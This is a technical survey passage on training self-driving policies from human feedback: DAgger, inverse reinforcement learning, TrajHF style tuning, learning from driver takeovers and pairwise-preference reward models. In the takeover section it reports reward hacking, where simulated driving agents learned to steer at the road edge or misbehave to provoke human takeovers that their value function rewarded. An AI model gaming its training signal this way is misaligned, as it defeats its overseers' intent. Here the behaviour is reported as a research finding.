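In early rounds the expert can share control, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never encounter. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies the $uT\varepsilon$ bound plus a constant, so DAgger doesn't quite guarantee the 0.2 in the example.

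Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering, and a linear model learned to steer from screen images shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Training on more of the person's laps didn't reduce falls, because the laps were all similar and taught the model little about recovering. DAgger added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images, per round. The kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

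Their second game, Super Mario Bros., shows the effect of the missing data more clearly. The expert always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the controller trained to copy it had no examples of what to do when pressed against one. It often ended up in that position and stayed there. With DAgger, it learned to get unstuck. The expert in this game was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, which could label thousands of situations without the fatigue a human expert would experience.

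A human expert would find step 3 much harder in a real car. The car has to drift towards the kerb before anyone can label the drift, and the expert has to judge how far to turn the wheel while their steering has no effect. Basic DAgger also gives every disagreement the same weight, so steering slightly wide beside a cliff counts no more than doing so in an empty car park.

Current driving research mostly still teaches the policy in situations it reached itself, but without a human teacher. Yang and colleagues describe two such methods, CRAFT and PaIR-Drive. CRAFT's teacher is a slowly updated copy of the policy, and PaIR-Drive's signal comes from expert demonstrations. In most such systems, the teacher's signal keeps reinforcement learning stable and is not the only thing training the policy. The closest human equivalent on public roads is a takeover, in which a driver corrects the policy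 in a situation it has just created.

### Inferring a reward from what drivers do

A demonstration identifies one trajectory and leaves all the others unranked. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to fill that gap. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it, while the inverse version starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The maximum-entropy form assumes that drivers usually, but not always, choose trajectories with a high reward:

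$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{r(\tau')}}, \qquad r(\tau) = \sum_k c_k f_k(\tau)$$

The sum in the denominator covers every trajectory $\tau'$ that the driver could have taken. Each $f_k$ is a measurable feature, such as clearance or delay, and training adjusts the weights $c_k$ to make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. With only two possible trajectories, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The method in effect treats each demonstration as a choice of one trajectory over all the others, although the driver was never shown them.

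Suppose a driver can pass a cyclist now or wait 2 seconds and pass with an extra metre of space, and waits 80% of the time. The rewards must then differ by $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. If $c_m$ is the reward for each extra metre and $c_s$ is the penalty for each second of waiting, then $c_m - 2c_s = 1.39$. Many pairs of weights satisfy that equation, so one kind of scene isn't enough. If the same driver waits only half the time when the extra metre requires waiting 4 seconds, then a metre is worth 4 seconds to this driver, so $c_m = 4c_s$, which gives $c_s = 0.69$ and $c_m = 2.77$. These weights also predict behaviour in scenes that aren't in the data. For example, if waiting 1 second gains half a metre, the driver should wait two times out of three.

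With real trajectories, nobody can list every alternative, so the algorithm has to approximate the sum. It adjusts each weight by the difference between the feature's value in the demonstrations and its average under the current model:

$$\frac{\partial \log P(\tau_{\text{demo}})}{\partial c_k} = f_k(\tau_{\text{demo}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P}\big[f_k(\tau)\big]$$

If people leave more space than the model predicts, the weight on space goes up. Training stops when the averages match.

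Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard used this kind of approach in *Learning driving styles for autonomous vehicles from demonstration* (2015). A person drove the car manually in the desired style, and the algorithm fitted a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) to those drives. The planner could then produce new trajectories in that style without anyone tuning acceleration limits and following distances by hand.

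The inferred reward can rank trajectories that nobody drove, but the ranking depends on the chosen features and on the assumption that drivers acted intentionally. A driver who passes close to a cyclist without noticing them looks the same in the recording as one who doesn't mind passing close. Telling the policy directly which of two trajectories is worse avoids this inference. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues tested whether training on such pairs improves on imitation alone.

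### TrajHF: copying a chosen style

Choosing demonstrations more carefully is another way to get more out of them. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes TrajHF, a method that does this, developed by researchers at Li Auto and several Chinese research institutions. Like Alpamayo-R1, their starting policy generated its plans by removing noise. It planned 4 seconds ahead from front camera images, laser scans and the car's recent motion. The researchers wanted to shift it towards a particular driving style. In the experiments they chose an "aggressive" style, which included overtaking a slow vehicle through the opposite lane.

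Most driving doesn't reveal a style, so the researchers first had to find scenes that do. They found manual annotation inefficient and takeovers more useful, because style matters in scenes where a driver takes control from a car that is too timid or too pushy. They sorted takeover data into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used the classes to write rules or train models that could find similar scenes in a much larger collection of driving.

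Within each scene they needed to label the moment the driver committed to the manoeuvre, because an earlier frame would come before the action that defines the style and a later one would show it already under way. They wrote rules that detect significant changes in speed or direction and tag those key frames automatically. People then checked a random sample and could revise the scene definitions. The resulting dataset had 4,489 clips with 78,041 frames, and 3,835 of the clips went into training.

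The paper's title and its statement of the problem, which refers to trajectories ranked by people, suggest ordinary RLHF. The training algorithm doesn't use any rankings. For each scene the policy samples 8 plans, and each plan gets a reward for being close to the aggressive drive in the recording:

$$R(\tau) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, D(\tau, \tau_{\text{demo}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, D(\tau_{\text{end}}, \tau_{\text{demo, end}})$$

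$D$ measures distance, once over the whole path and once at its endpoint. GRPO then reinforces the plans that are closer to the demonstration than the group's average, and a small extra loss keeps the policy near its original behaviour. Humans contribute the demonstration and the takeovers and checks that helped to select it, so the method is essentially imitation learning with a reinforcement-learning update.

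Li and colleagues compared it with supervised tuning, which continued the original training on the aggressive clips. The distances below, in metres, are between the plans and the recorded drives.

| Policy | Mean ADE, ordinary clips | Mean ADE, aggressive clips | Best-sample ADE, aggressive clips | Judged better than or equal to the untuned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 1.04 | 1.49 | 0.77 | – |
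| Supervised tuning | 1.23 | 1.25 | 0.73 | 65% |
| TrajHF | 0.91 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 75% |

TrajHF brought the plans closer to the recordings on average, even on ordinary clips, but moved the best plan further away. The method reduced the variety of the plans, so fewer were very close to the recordings or far from them. Supervised tuning kept more variety and did worse on ordinary driving.

The last column comes from a blind test in which five professional annotators who regularly label driving style compared pairs of plans for 199 clips. For each pair, they chose the plan that better fitted the aggressive style or called a tie. Li and colleagues used human judges because ADE penalises a plan for overtaking more slowly than the recorded driver, even though it still overtakes. Their training reward has the same weakness because it gives no particular credit for overtaking.

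The 75% is less impressive than it sounds because it includes ties. An exact copy of the untuned policy would score 100%. A more useful measure is how often annotators preferred the untuned policy, which was 25% of the time against TrajHF and 35% against supervised tuning. The researchers also hand-picked the 199 clips because the untuned policy clearly missed the desired style in them, which made it easier for both tuned versions to win. Nobody compared the two tuned versions directly.

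The annotators judged style, not safety, and the clips were recordings in which other road users couldn't react. In one example, the tuned policy moves into the opposite lane to get round people ahead while a vehicle is approaching. The paper also reports a NAVSIM benchmark score, but that score doesn't show how safely the aggressive policy would drive, because for that test the researchers left out Li Auto's general driving data and the system selected its plan from 100 candidates.

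### Whether people want their own driving style

Somebody has to choose the style that TrajHF copies, and the owner's driving seems like a natural default. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested that idea with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session, they rode as passengers through some of the same traffic situations while the car drove in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's.

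The participants didn't know that one of the drives was theirs. In pilot runs, some people had recognised their own driving by the jerks that the simulator's oversensitive steering caused, so the researchers smoothed the paths, changed the scenery and shuffled the order. The researchers measured how defensive each drive was from features such as the distance to the car in front and the speed through turns.

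On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of the four tasks. The difference was clear only for changing lanes in front of a fast-approaching car and turning left at traffic lights, so the preferred style seems to depend on the situation.

On each task, 80–93% of the students preferred the drive they believed was closest to their own style, but 46–67% misidentified their own driving. One student complained about their own lane change that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably". Asking people to demonstrate the style they want therefore may not work, because they will demonstrate how they drive. People who ask for "a car that drives like me" may be sincere but wrong about how they drive.

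A study of fifteen students in front of a projection screen, with no sensation of movement, is weak evidence for a general rule, but later findings are mostly consistent with it. Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021) covers research at Florida Atlantic University with 352 people, most of whom wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving. In the simulator study *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), only some participants preferred a style like their own, and the majority favoured a passive style that adapted to traffic. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, people preferred automated driving that was slower and smoother than their manual driving and left larger gaps.

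*The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing* also found that drivers preferred a system whose lane changes were quite different from their own. But that system required less effort from them than the alternative, so they may have preferred it more for the reduced effort than for its lane-changing style.

Researchers disagree about whether an automated car should copy its driver's style. In *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023) report that earlier studies agree that copying it has benefits, including greater comfort, and ask whether those benefits vary with trust, weather and traffic. Personality may also matter. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, people found a defensive style more comfortable than an aggressive one, but those who like strong sensations rated the aggressive style as more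 natural.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating driving style as a single trait. Chen Peng's thesis suggests that matching a person's usual speed could make automated driving more comfortable, while matching their lateral jerk (how abruptly sideways acceleration changes) could make it less comfortable. A developer could then base the speed on the owner's recorded drives and model the steering on a smoother driver.

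## Learning from takeovers

When a person takes the wheel from an automated car, its developers get unusually complete feedback. The takeover identifies a failure and when it happened, and the driving that follows is a correction. Demonstrations usually contain no failure, and a comparison of two clips doesn't show which moment of the losing clip was at fault. Like DAgger, takeovers provide corrections in situations the policy got into by itself, but in a takeover the person's steering controls the car.

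Drivers of partly automated cars have to supervise the system anyway, so developers get feedback from takeovers without paying for labels. This feedback is harder to interpret than to collect, because drivers also take over for reasons other than a policy mistake, such as turning into a side street. When they do respond to a mistake, they often react only after the policy has made it.

### From a log to training examples

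Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, used takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Their policy plans 6 seconds ahead and replans ten times a second, while a driver or safety tester supervises. Turning such logs into training data takes four steps:

1. Cut the log around the takeover. Each segment in this dataset lasts 60 seconds, half before the takeover and half after, and contains the sensor data, the policy's plans and the path the car took.
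2. Discard unusable recordings, such as those with missing sensor data. This left 11,162 segments with about 4 million frames.
3. Label what remains. The last few seconds before the takeover count as bad driving and the person's driving afterwards as good. Automated driving well before the takeover usually counts as acceptable, since nobody objected to it.
4. Train the policy to make the good driving more likely and the bad driving less likely. Developers normally mix in ordinary driving so that the policy doesn't forget how to handle routine roads.

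When a driver takes over, "bad driving" can mean either the policy's plan at that moment or the path the car had followed until then. Nobody knows how the plan would have ended, because the driver stopped the car from carrying it out. The problem with using the path is that most of it may have been fine.

Some takeovers happen for reasons other than a near miss. In this dataset, 36% of takeovers involved navigation (such as failing to follow a right turn), 34% involved lane changes and 22% involved avoiding obstacles.

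### Copying the correction

The simplest approach ignores the bad driving and imitates the good. If $s$ is a situation in which the person had control and $a_h$ is what the person did, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}} = -\log \pi(a_h \mid s)$$

Learning from takeovers is ordinary imitation learning with better-chosen training situations. The best-known version is human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), in which the person decides when to take over.

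Ren and colleagues tried imitating their takeover recordings directly. This raised the success rate from 71% to 75% in 587 simulated scenes, reconstructed from takeovers kept out of the training data. But the recordings include the seconds before the takeover, and copying those teaches the policy to react as late as the driver did. The loss also doesn't use the action that the driver rejected.

### Giving actions a value

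Earlier research used takeovers to train agents from scratch in simulators, with a person as co-driver. The agents learned a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates how well things will go if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and chose actions with high values. These values normally come from a reward, but the researchers derived them from takeovers.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, called their method HACO. Whenever the person has control, the system records both the person's action $a_h$ and the action $a_n$ that the agent would have taken. Training then minimises

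$$Q(s, a_n) - Q(s, a_h)$$

which raises the value of the person's action and lowers the value of the agent's. A second term spreads these values to earlier steps by pulling each action's value towards a fixed fraction of the value of what comes next. With a fraction of 0.9, an action that leads to a situation worth 1 is worth 0.9, and the action before it is worth 0.81.

Values are then highest where the person is driving, so the agent can gain by provoking takeovers. In one test it learned to drive straight at the edge of the road. Li and colleagues therefore added a penalty for triggering a takeover, but a fixed penalty of 1 produced an agent that never left its starting point. They attributed this to the delay between a mistake and the person's reaction. By the time the person intervenes, the agent may already be acting correctly, but it still receives the full penalty.

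Their solution was to make the cost depend on how much the two actions differ in direction:

$$C = 1 - \frac{a_n \cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n \rVert\, \lVert a_h \rVert}$$

An action consists of a steering value and an acceleration value. If the agent brakes when the person brakes, the cost is 0, and if it accelerates instead, the cost is 2. The cost doesn't depend on the strength of the action, so an agent that brakes half as hard as the person also has a cost of 0.

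Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, replaced the difference with fixed targets of +1 for the person's action and −1 for the agent's:

$$\big(Q(s,a_h) - 1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a_n) + 1\big)^2$$

Fixed targets keep the values from growing without limit. The success rate fell from 86% to 22% when the values weren't spread to other steps. Peng and colleagues explain that they couldn't simply use +1 and −1 as rewards because reinforcement learning requires the situation that each action led to, and the agent's rejected action never happened. When they rewarded only the person's actions, the agent again learned to misbehave so that the person would take over.

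### Pairing the correction with the rejected action

TakeAD uses the rejected action through a preference loss instead of a value function. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, start from a policy that has already learned to drive by imitation. It chooses from a fixed menu of 4,096 trajectories and from a smaller menu of steering, throttle and brake commands, so every option has a probability. For each moment of a takeover, the expert's choice $a_h$ is the preferred option, and the policy's own most probable choice $a_n$ is the rejected one. The loss is a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy:

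$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a_h \mid s) - \beta \log \pi(a_n \mid s) - m\big)$$

The margin $m$ and the scale $\beta$ are both 0.1. If the policy assigns a probability of 5% to the expert's option and 60% to its most probable option, the loss is 0.88. The loss falls to 0.74 when the expert's option becomes the most probable, and training on the pair then stops.

In TakeAD, the expert that takes over is PDM-Lite, a rule-based program rather than a person. It reads the exact positions of vehicles and roads from the CARLA driving simulator, and takes control for 2 seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs too much from the policy's. Any human judgement in the data comes from the people who wrote the program's rules.

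In each round of training, the model first learns to copy the expert's driving and is then trained with the preference loss. Liu and colleagues tested the two stages separately on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 difficult routes in CARLA. One round of copying alone raised the share of routes completed without a violation from 25% to 30%. The preference loss alone raised it to 33%, and the combination raised it to 35%. After four rounds of both stages, the share reached 41%, and a fifth round brought no clear gain. The rejected action therefore seems to add useful information, though the gain from combining the stages was small.

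### Projecting the failure into coming states

If a driver intervenes early, the car never reaches the dangerous situation, so the policy isn't trained on it. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) addresses this by predicting where the car would go over the next second if the policy repeated its current action, and showing this path on the screen. If the driver takes over, the algorithm assumes that the driver would prefer the same correction in the first few predicted states.

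Suppose the agent is drifting right towards a parked van at 15 m/s, and the person steers left. The forecast puts the car 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6 metres further along after 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 seconds. The algorithm stores the pair "steer left rather than carry on" for the current state and each of the four forecast states, so one step of human driving produces five training pairs. It trains on them with TakeAD's pair loss, without the margin, and adds the copying loss for the states in which the person actually drove.

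A longer forecast covers more dangerous states but makes the labels less reliable. Half a second later, gentle steering may no longer be enough and the person might brake hard. Cai and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound on how much worse the trained policy $\pi$ is than the person $\pi_h$, where $J$ is now the expected total reward:

$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi) = O\big(\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}\big)$$

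Here $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ is the mismatch between the states in the preference data and those the policy visits, $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ is the labelling error, and $\epsilon$ is the error left after training. As the forecast gets longer, $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ shrinks but $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ grows. In the driving experiments, a forecast of four steps (0.4 seconds) worked best.

Cai and colleagues tested the parts of the method using a trained network in place of the person. The full method succeeded on 81% of routes, compared with 42% when it only copied the corrections. With a crude forecast that assumed all other traffic stood still, it succeeded on 78%, almost as well as with the simulator's own forecast. This matters because real cars can't exactly simulate the traffic around them.

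### Dating the error

Predictive Preference Learning extends the label forwards from the takeover, but the policy's mistake often happened earlier. Suppose a car starts to pull out in front of a faster vehicle, and the driver takes over one second later. If developers label the 6 seconds before the takeover as bad, then at ten frames a second they label 60 frames, 50 of them from before the policy did anything wrong.

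A shorter window would work in this case but not in others. Suppose the car approaches a stationary queue at 15 m/s, and the driver takes over 25 metres before it. The driver now has to brake at 4.5 m/s² to stop in time. Stopping at a gentler 2.5 m/s² takes 45 metres, so the policy should have started braking 1.3 seconds before the takeover, which a one-second window would miss.

Ren and colleagues use the 6-second window but soften what the label means. They train a second network to score possible paths. For any frame with a takeover in the next 6 seconds, the recorded path counts as negative, and the loss is

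$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unpaired}} = \log\big(1 + e^{\,s(\tau^*) - \tilde{s}}\big), \qquad \tilde{s} = \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\,s(\tau_i)}\Big)$$

where $s(\tau^*)$ is the score of the recorded path and $\tilde{s}$ is a kind of average score for $n$ alternatives. This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, with the recorded path as the loser and the whole pool of alternatives as the winner. The method is "unpaired" because nobody has to decide which particular alternative was better.

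A second loss teaches the network good driving by rewarding it for choosing the alternative closest to the recorded path. This loss has full weight for ordinary driving and for the person's driving after the takeover, but a tenth of that weight for the 6 seconds before it.

The alternatives include the policy's own 32 plans, randomly altered versions of them, and copies of the driver's correction that start 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. If the best alternative scores clearly higher than the recorded path, the policy learns to imitate that alternative for that frame instead. This happened for 34% of the frames in the window. The other frames kept their recorded path, which limits the harm from treating good driving as bad. When the researchers removed these safeguards, the replacement rate rose to 78% and the success rate fell by 2 percentage points.

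Shifting the correction fixes its timing but not its harshness. In the queue example, starting the driver's braking 1.5 seconds earlier would make the car brake just as hard and stop 22.5 metres short of the queue. The altered versions of the policy's own plans can provide gentler options, and removing them lowered the success rate from 81% to 73%. Limiting shifts to 1.5 seconds also lowered it, to 76%, so many of the useful corrections may have begun at least 2 seconds before the takeover.

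Every frame in the window still gets the same negative label, even though the recorded paths differ greatly. The path for a frame 5.9 seconds before the takeover is almost entirely automated driving, while the path for a frame 0.1 seconds before it is almost entirely the driver's correction. The shared label makes sense only if it means that something better was possible, not that the recorded driving was bad.

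*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes back only one second before the takeover and labels those frames with warnings instead of actions, because nobody knows exactly what the expert would have done then. Its policy, TakeVLA, writes a short explanation before planning a path, and the training teaches it to write a warning there, such as an instruction to stop to avoid a collision. The warnings increased the average time to collision (the gap to another road user divided by the closing speed) from 7.5 to 8.0 seconds but barely changed the overall driving score. The paper then trains the policy with GRPO in reconstructed takeover scenes, using a reward that penalises collisions and distance from the expert's path.

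Every frame in that second gets the same warning, although the right speed and path change from frame to frame. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a plan for each frame. It simulates a few seconds of driving for many combinations of path and speed, and keeps those that avoid the crash. It also uses the simulations to let the expert take over near the last moment when a crash can still be avoided. The method raised the success rate by 6 percentage points on Bench2Drive, and from 55% to 66% on a test with unfamiliar situations. The simulations assume that other road users carry on as they are, and the expert is again a program in a simulator.

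Comparing the car with an ordinary driver could also help to find where an error started. Wang and Zhou (*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, 2026) fitted a simple model of human braking to what drivers did after takeovers, then applied it to the automated driving beforehand. The system was more likely to disengage when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the remaining gap, than the model predicted. Wang and Zhou didn't train a policy this way, but a developer could use such a model to estimate when the error started, by finding when the car departed from normal human braking. This would only work when the car is following another vehicle.

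### How strong the results are

The table below gives success rates. The tests differ, so the rates are comparable only within a row. MetaDrive is a simulator that generates random road layouts.

| Method | Source | Who takes over, and where | Takeover data | Success rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | Li and colleagues | Person, MetaDrive | 8,316 of 30,000 steps | 83% | HG-DAgger 4% |
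| Proxy Value Propagation | Peng and colleagues | Person, MetaDrive | 14,600 of 40,000 steps | 86% | HACO 14%, HG-DAgger 5% |
| Predictive Preference Learning | Cai and colleagues | Person, MetaDrive | 2,900 of 10,000 steps | 76% | Proxy Value Propagation 46% |
| TakeAD | Liu and colleagues | Program, CARLA | 5,799–8,596 samples per round | 41% | Same policy before: 25% |
| TakeVLA | Gao and colleagues | Program, CARLA | About 50,000 samples per round | 74% | Same policy before: 65% |
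| Unpaired penalty | Ren and colleagues | People, real roads (tested in simulation) | 11,162 takeovers | 82% | Before: 71%; direct copying: 75% |

The MetaDrive papers count the steps a person controlled, not separate takeovers. At ten steps a second, 2,900 steps is less than five minutes of human driving, which is very little for an agent with no prior training.

The ranking of these methods is less certain than the table suggests. HACO succeeded on 83% of routes in the paper that introduced it, but on 14% and 11% in the two later papers. The later experiments used different controls and different amounts of training, and a method that depends on one person's reactions is hard to reproduce. HG-DAgger's very low scores are also weak evidence about how well copying corrections works when the policy already drives well. In that setting, copying produced moderate gains.

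The fleet study is the most relevant to real cars because actual drivers made the takeovers. Its full method passed 479 of the 587 test scenes, compared with 442 for direct copying and 416 for the original policy. Ren and colleagues also tested preference pairs inspired by TakeAD, which scored 76%, compared with 81% for the unpaired penalty on nearly the same scenes. These pairs treated the recorded path as preferred even when it contained the mistake. TakeAD itself avoids much of this problem because its expert reacts quickly and its pairs come from after the takeover.

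The surrounding traffic in these test scenes replayed its recorded movements, and the checks the paper lists are for collisions and invalid output. A policy that brakes more often than necessary could pass them.

### When a takeover misleads

Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers of cars with partial automation. They analyzed only 6,206, after removing unclear cases and those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light or sign. Most raw takeovers in that dataset were therefore unsuitable as evidence of bad lane keeping or car following. Developers can filter in the same way, and TrajHF sorted takeovers by cause before using them to find scenes. But a filter based on what the car did next can't distinguish a driver who brakes out of nervousness from one who has spotted a hazard, because both produce the same log.

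Takeovers that aren't caused by errors become a bigger problem as policies improve. Suppose a car has 20 takeovers per 1,000 km, half of them due to errors. If an improved policy makes a tenth as many errors, the car has 11 takeovers over the same distance, and 10 of them have nothing to do with errors.

Late reactions are also common. In 78.5% of the 2,031 takeovers where the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead, the smallest time to collision was lower in the 5 seconds after the system disengaged than in the 5 seconds before. This doesn't prove that the drivers were slow, because a car keeps closing in until the brakes take effect, but it does mean that the start of a "good" correction often contains the most dangerous moment of the event. The recorded takeover time is also imprecise. In about two thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before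 the system disengaged, so the last frames of "automated" driving already include some of the correction.

Even prompt corrections can be poor. Zhong and colleagues examined the plans that PDM-Lite proposed in the moments before a crash and found that about 30% would still have ended in a collision. PDM-Lite follows a fixed route and mostly just brakes, even where steering round the obstacle would have worked. Human corrections are biased too. Li and colleagues noticed that people usually rescue a car by slowing it down, and their agent learned to drive slowly and yield too often at junctions. Mixing in ordinary driving data may reduce this effect. In TakeVLA's first stage of training, the policy did best when takeover data made up 20% of the examples and worst when it made up all of them.

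Errors that drivers let pass are harder to find, because they leave no mark in the log. Peng and colleagues prove that the share of unwanted actions during training is at most

$$\kappa + \varepsilon\,\psi$$

where $\kappa$ is the share of steps with a bad action that the person fails to stop, $\varepsilon$ is the person's own error rate and $\psi$ is the share of steps in which the person drives. If $\kappa$ is 1%, $\varepsilon$ is 2% and $\psi$ is 37%, as in their main experiment, the limit is about 1.7%, and missed errors account for more than half of it. Most of these methods go further and treat driving that nobody interrupted as acceptable, so tolerated mistakes become part of what the policy learns. In a single run of HACO in which the person intervened less often and for longer, the success rate was 40% instead of 83%.

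Someone also has to watch the car the whole time. Peng and colleagues assume the supervisor is always attentive, but they limited sessions to an hour, with at least three hours of rest afterwards. Participants found it especially tiring to supervise an agent with randomness in its steering, so the researchers removed the randomness. Cai and colleagues show the predicted path, so the supervisor doesn't have to guess what the car is about to do. Owners who supervise their own cars for months get no such rest periods, and their attention probably varies much more.

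Takeovers become scarce just as the remaining errors become harder to find. If the average distance between takeovers rises from 50 km to 5,000 km, a fleet has to drive a hundred times as far to collect the same number. Developers can make better use of the few they have. Peng and colleagues draw half of every training batch from takeovers, and without this rule their success rate in CARLA fell from 73% to 33%. But a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel produces no takeovers. Its developer can let a program take over in simulation, or have software flag poor driving on the road, as Waymo does with its Critic. In both cases software identifies the mistakes, and people can influence what counts as one only through the software's rules or training data.

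## Comparing pairs of driving clips to train a reward model

People can give feedback without being in the car by watching two clips of its driving, real or simulated, and picking the better one. Training on those choices is RLHF in the ordinary sense. Researchers have tried it on driving since at least 2017, mostly in simulators. The early reward functions were one-line formulas, and the later ones are neural networks.

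### Learning a driver's priorities

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, turned to comparisons because people find it hard to demonstrate some manoeuvres, such as aggressive ones, or to put a number on how good a trajectory is. This line of work gives a trajectory $\tau$ a reward that is a weighted sum of hand-written features:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_k w_k\, \Phi_k(\tau)$$

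Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, used a reward with four features: staying near the centre of a lane, keeping to a target speed, pointing along the road and keeping away from the other car. Inverse reinforcement learning often uses the same kind of reward, but here the weights come from comparisons instead of demonstrations.

The algorithm starts with a probability for every possible set of weights. After each answer it multiplies that probability by the chance that a person with those weights would have given the answer, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

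$$p(w \mid A \text{ preferred}) \;\propto\; \sigma\big(R_w(A) - R_w(B)\big)\; p(w)$$

Suppose only clearance and speed matter. Clip A has a clearance of 0.9 and a speed of 0.4, and clip B has a clearance of 0.3 and a speed of 1.0. The algorithm initially assigns equal probability to three types of passenger. The person then picks A.

| Type of passenger | Weights (clearance, speed) | Probability before | Chance of picking A | Probability after |
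|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4, 1 | 33% | 86% | 57% |
| Balanced | 2.5, 2.5 | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Hurried | 1, 4 | 33% | 14% | 9% |

The average weight on clearance rises from 2.5 to 3.2, and the average weight on speed falls to 1.8. If the person gives the same answer to a second pair like this one, the probabilities become 73%, 25% and 2%. Real systems allow any combination of weights and track thousands of sampled combinations, but the update is the same.

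Because each answer gives so little information, the choice of pairs matters a lot. Sadigh and colleagues picked the pair expected to remove the most "volume" from the set of plausible weights. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) used a version of this measure that equals $2p(1-p)$ for a choice between two clips, where $p$ is the predicted chance that the person picks A, averaged over the plausible weights. The score is highest when $p$ is 50%, as in the example.

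Unfortunately, two identical clips also have a $p$ of 50%, so they get the highest possible score even though the answer would be worthless. Information gain avoids this by subtracting the uncertainty that would remain even if the algorithm knew the person's weights:

$$I = H(p) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(P(A \mid w))\big]$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answer in bits. The pair in the example is worth 0.27 bits, and a pair of identical clips is worth 0. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found that pairs chosen naively to reduce the algorithm's uncertainty can be very hard for people to judge. They recommend weighing what a correct answer would reveal against the person's ability to give one confidently.

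Informative pairs can also show absurd driving. In an example from Katz and colleagues, a person has to choose between a car that repeatedly crashes into another vehicle and one that leaves the road and drives backwards. The choice gives some information about the relative weights of collisions and lane keeping, but nobody wants either drive. Katz and colleagues therefore showed only trajectories that were optimal for some plausible set of weights, and chose two sets of weights that were both likely and far apart.

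The person also has to wait while the computer designs each pair, so *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) introduced a way to generate pairs in batches.

Katz and colleagues tested their method on 15 licensed drivers, who each compared 100 pairs. With the four hand-written features, the best trajectory was almost identical for 14 of the drivers. The fifteenth had often picked clips of the car reversing, and that driver's best trajectory began in reverse. Comparisons can only set the weights of features someone has already defined, and these four could capture little variation in personal taste.

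The researchers then used a small neural network to learn one extra feature from each driver's answers. This improved predictions on 75 further pairs for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%, and the best trajectories became more varied. The network's inputs limited what it could learn. For one driver, the feature gave the same value whether the other car was ahead or behind, because the network received only the distance between the cars. With an input showing whether the gap was opening or closing, it learned that this driver preferred to be in front.

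### Cautious and aggressive lane changes

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Lane Changing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the whole RLHF procedure to a driving policy in the traffic simulator SUMO. They first trained a policy with a hand-written reward function that rewarded speed and subtracted 10 for a collision and 1 for every lane change. The policy could change lanes left or right, stay in its lane, accelerate or brake.

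The car drove in two situations. In the first, it entered a 600-metre road at 40 km/h, with a stationary vehicle in its lane 180 metres along. In the second, it drove at 80–120 km/h on a 1,000-metre road among vehicles that went no faster than 72 km/h and never changed lanes. The researchers cut the drives into clips of 5 seconds for the first situation and 8 seconds for the second, and collected 6,000 sets of clips.

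People who preferred either a conservative or an aggressive style then labelled the clips. They saw two at a time and could skip a pair if they had no clear preference. For each style, the researchers trained a small LSTM (long short-term memory network, which reads a sequence step by step) to classify clips as preferred or not preferred. The LSTM's output replaced the hand-written reward in a second round of reinforcement learning, which changed only the last two layers of the policy to preserve the policy's ability to drive.

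The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of each policy and measured how far the car was from the vehicle ahead when it changed lanes. The table shows the changes relative to the policy before fine-tuning.

| Situation | Aggressive policy: lane changes within 40 metres | Conservative policy: lane changes beyond 40 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | +49.1% | +6.7% |
| Moving traffic | +27.4% | +35.5% |

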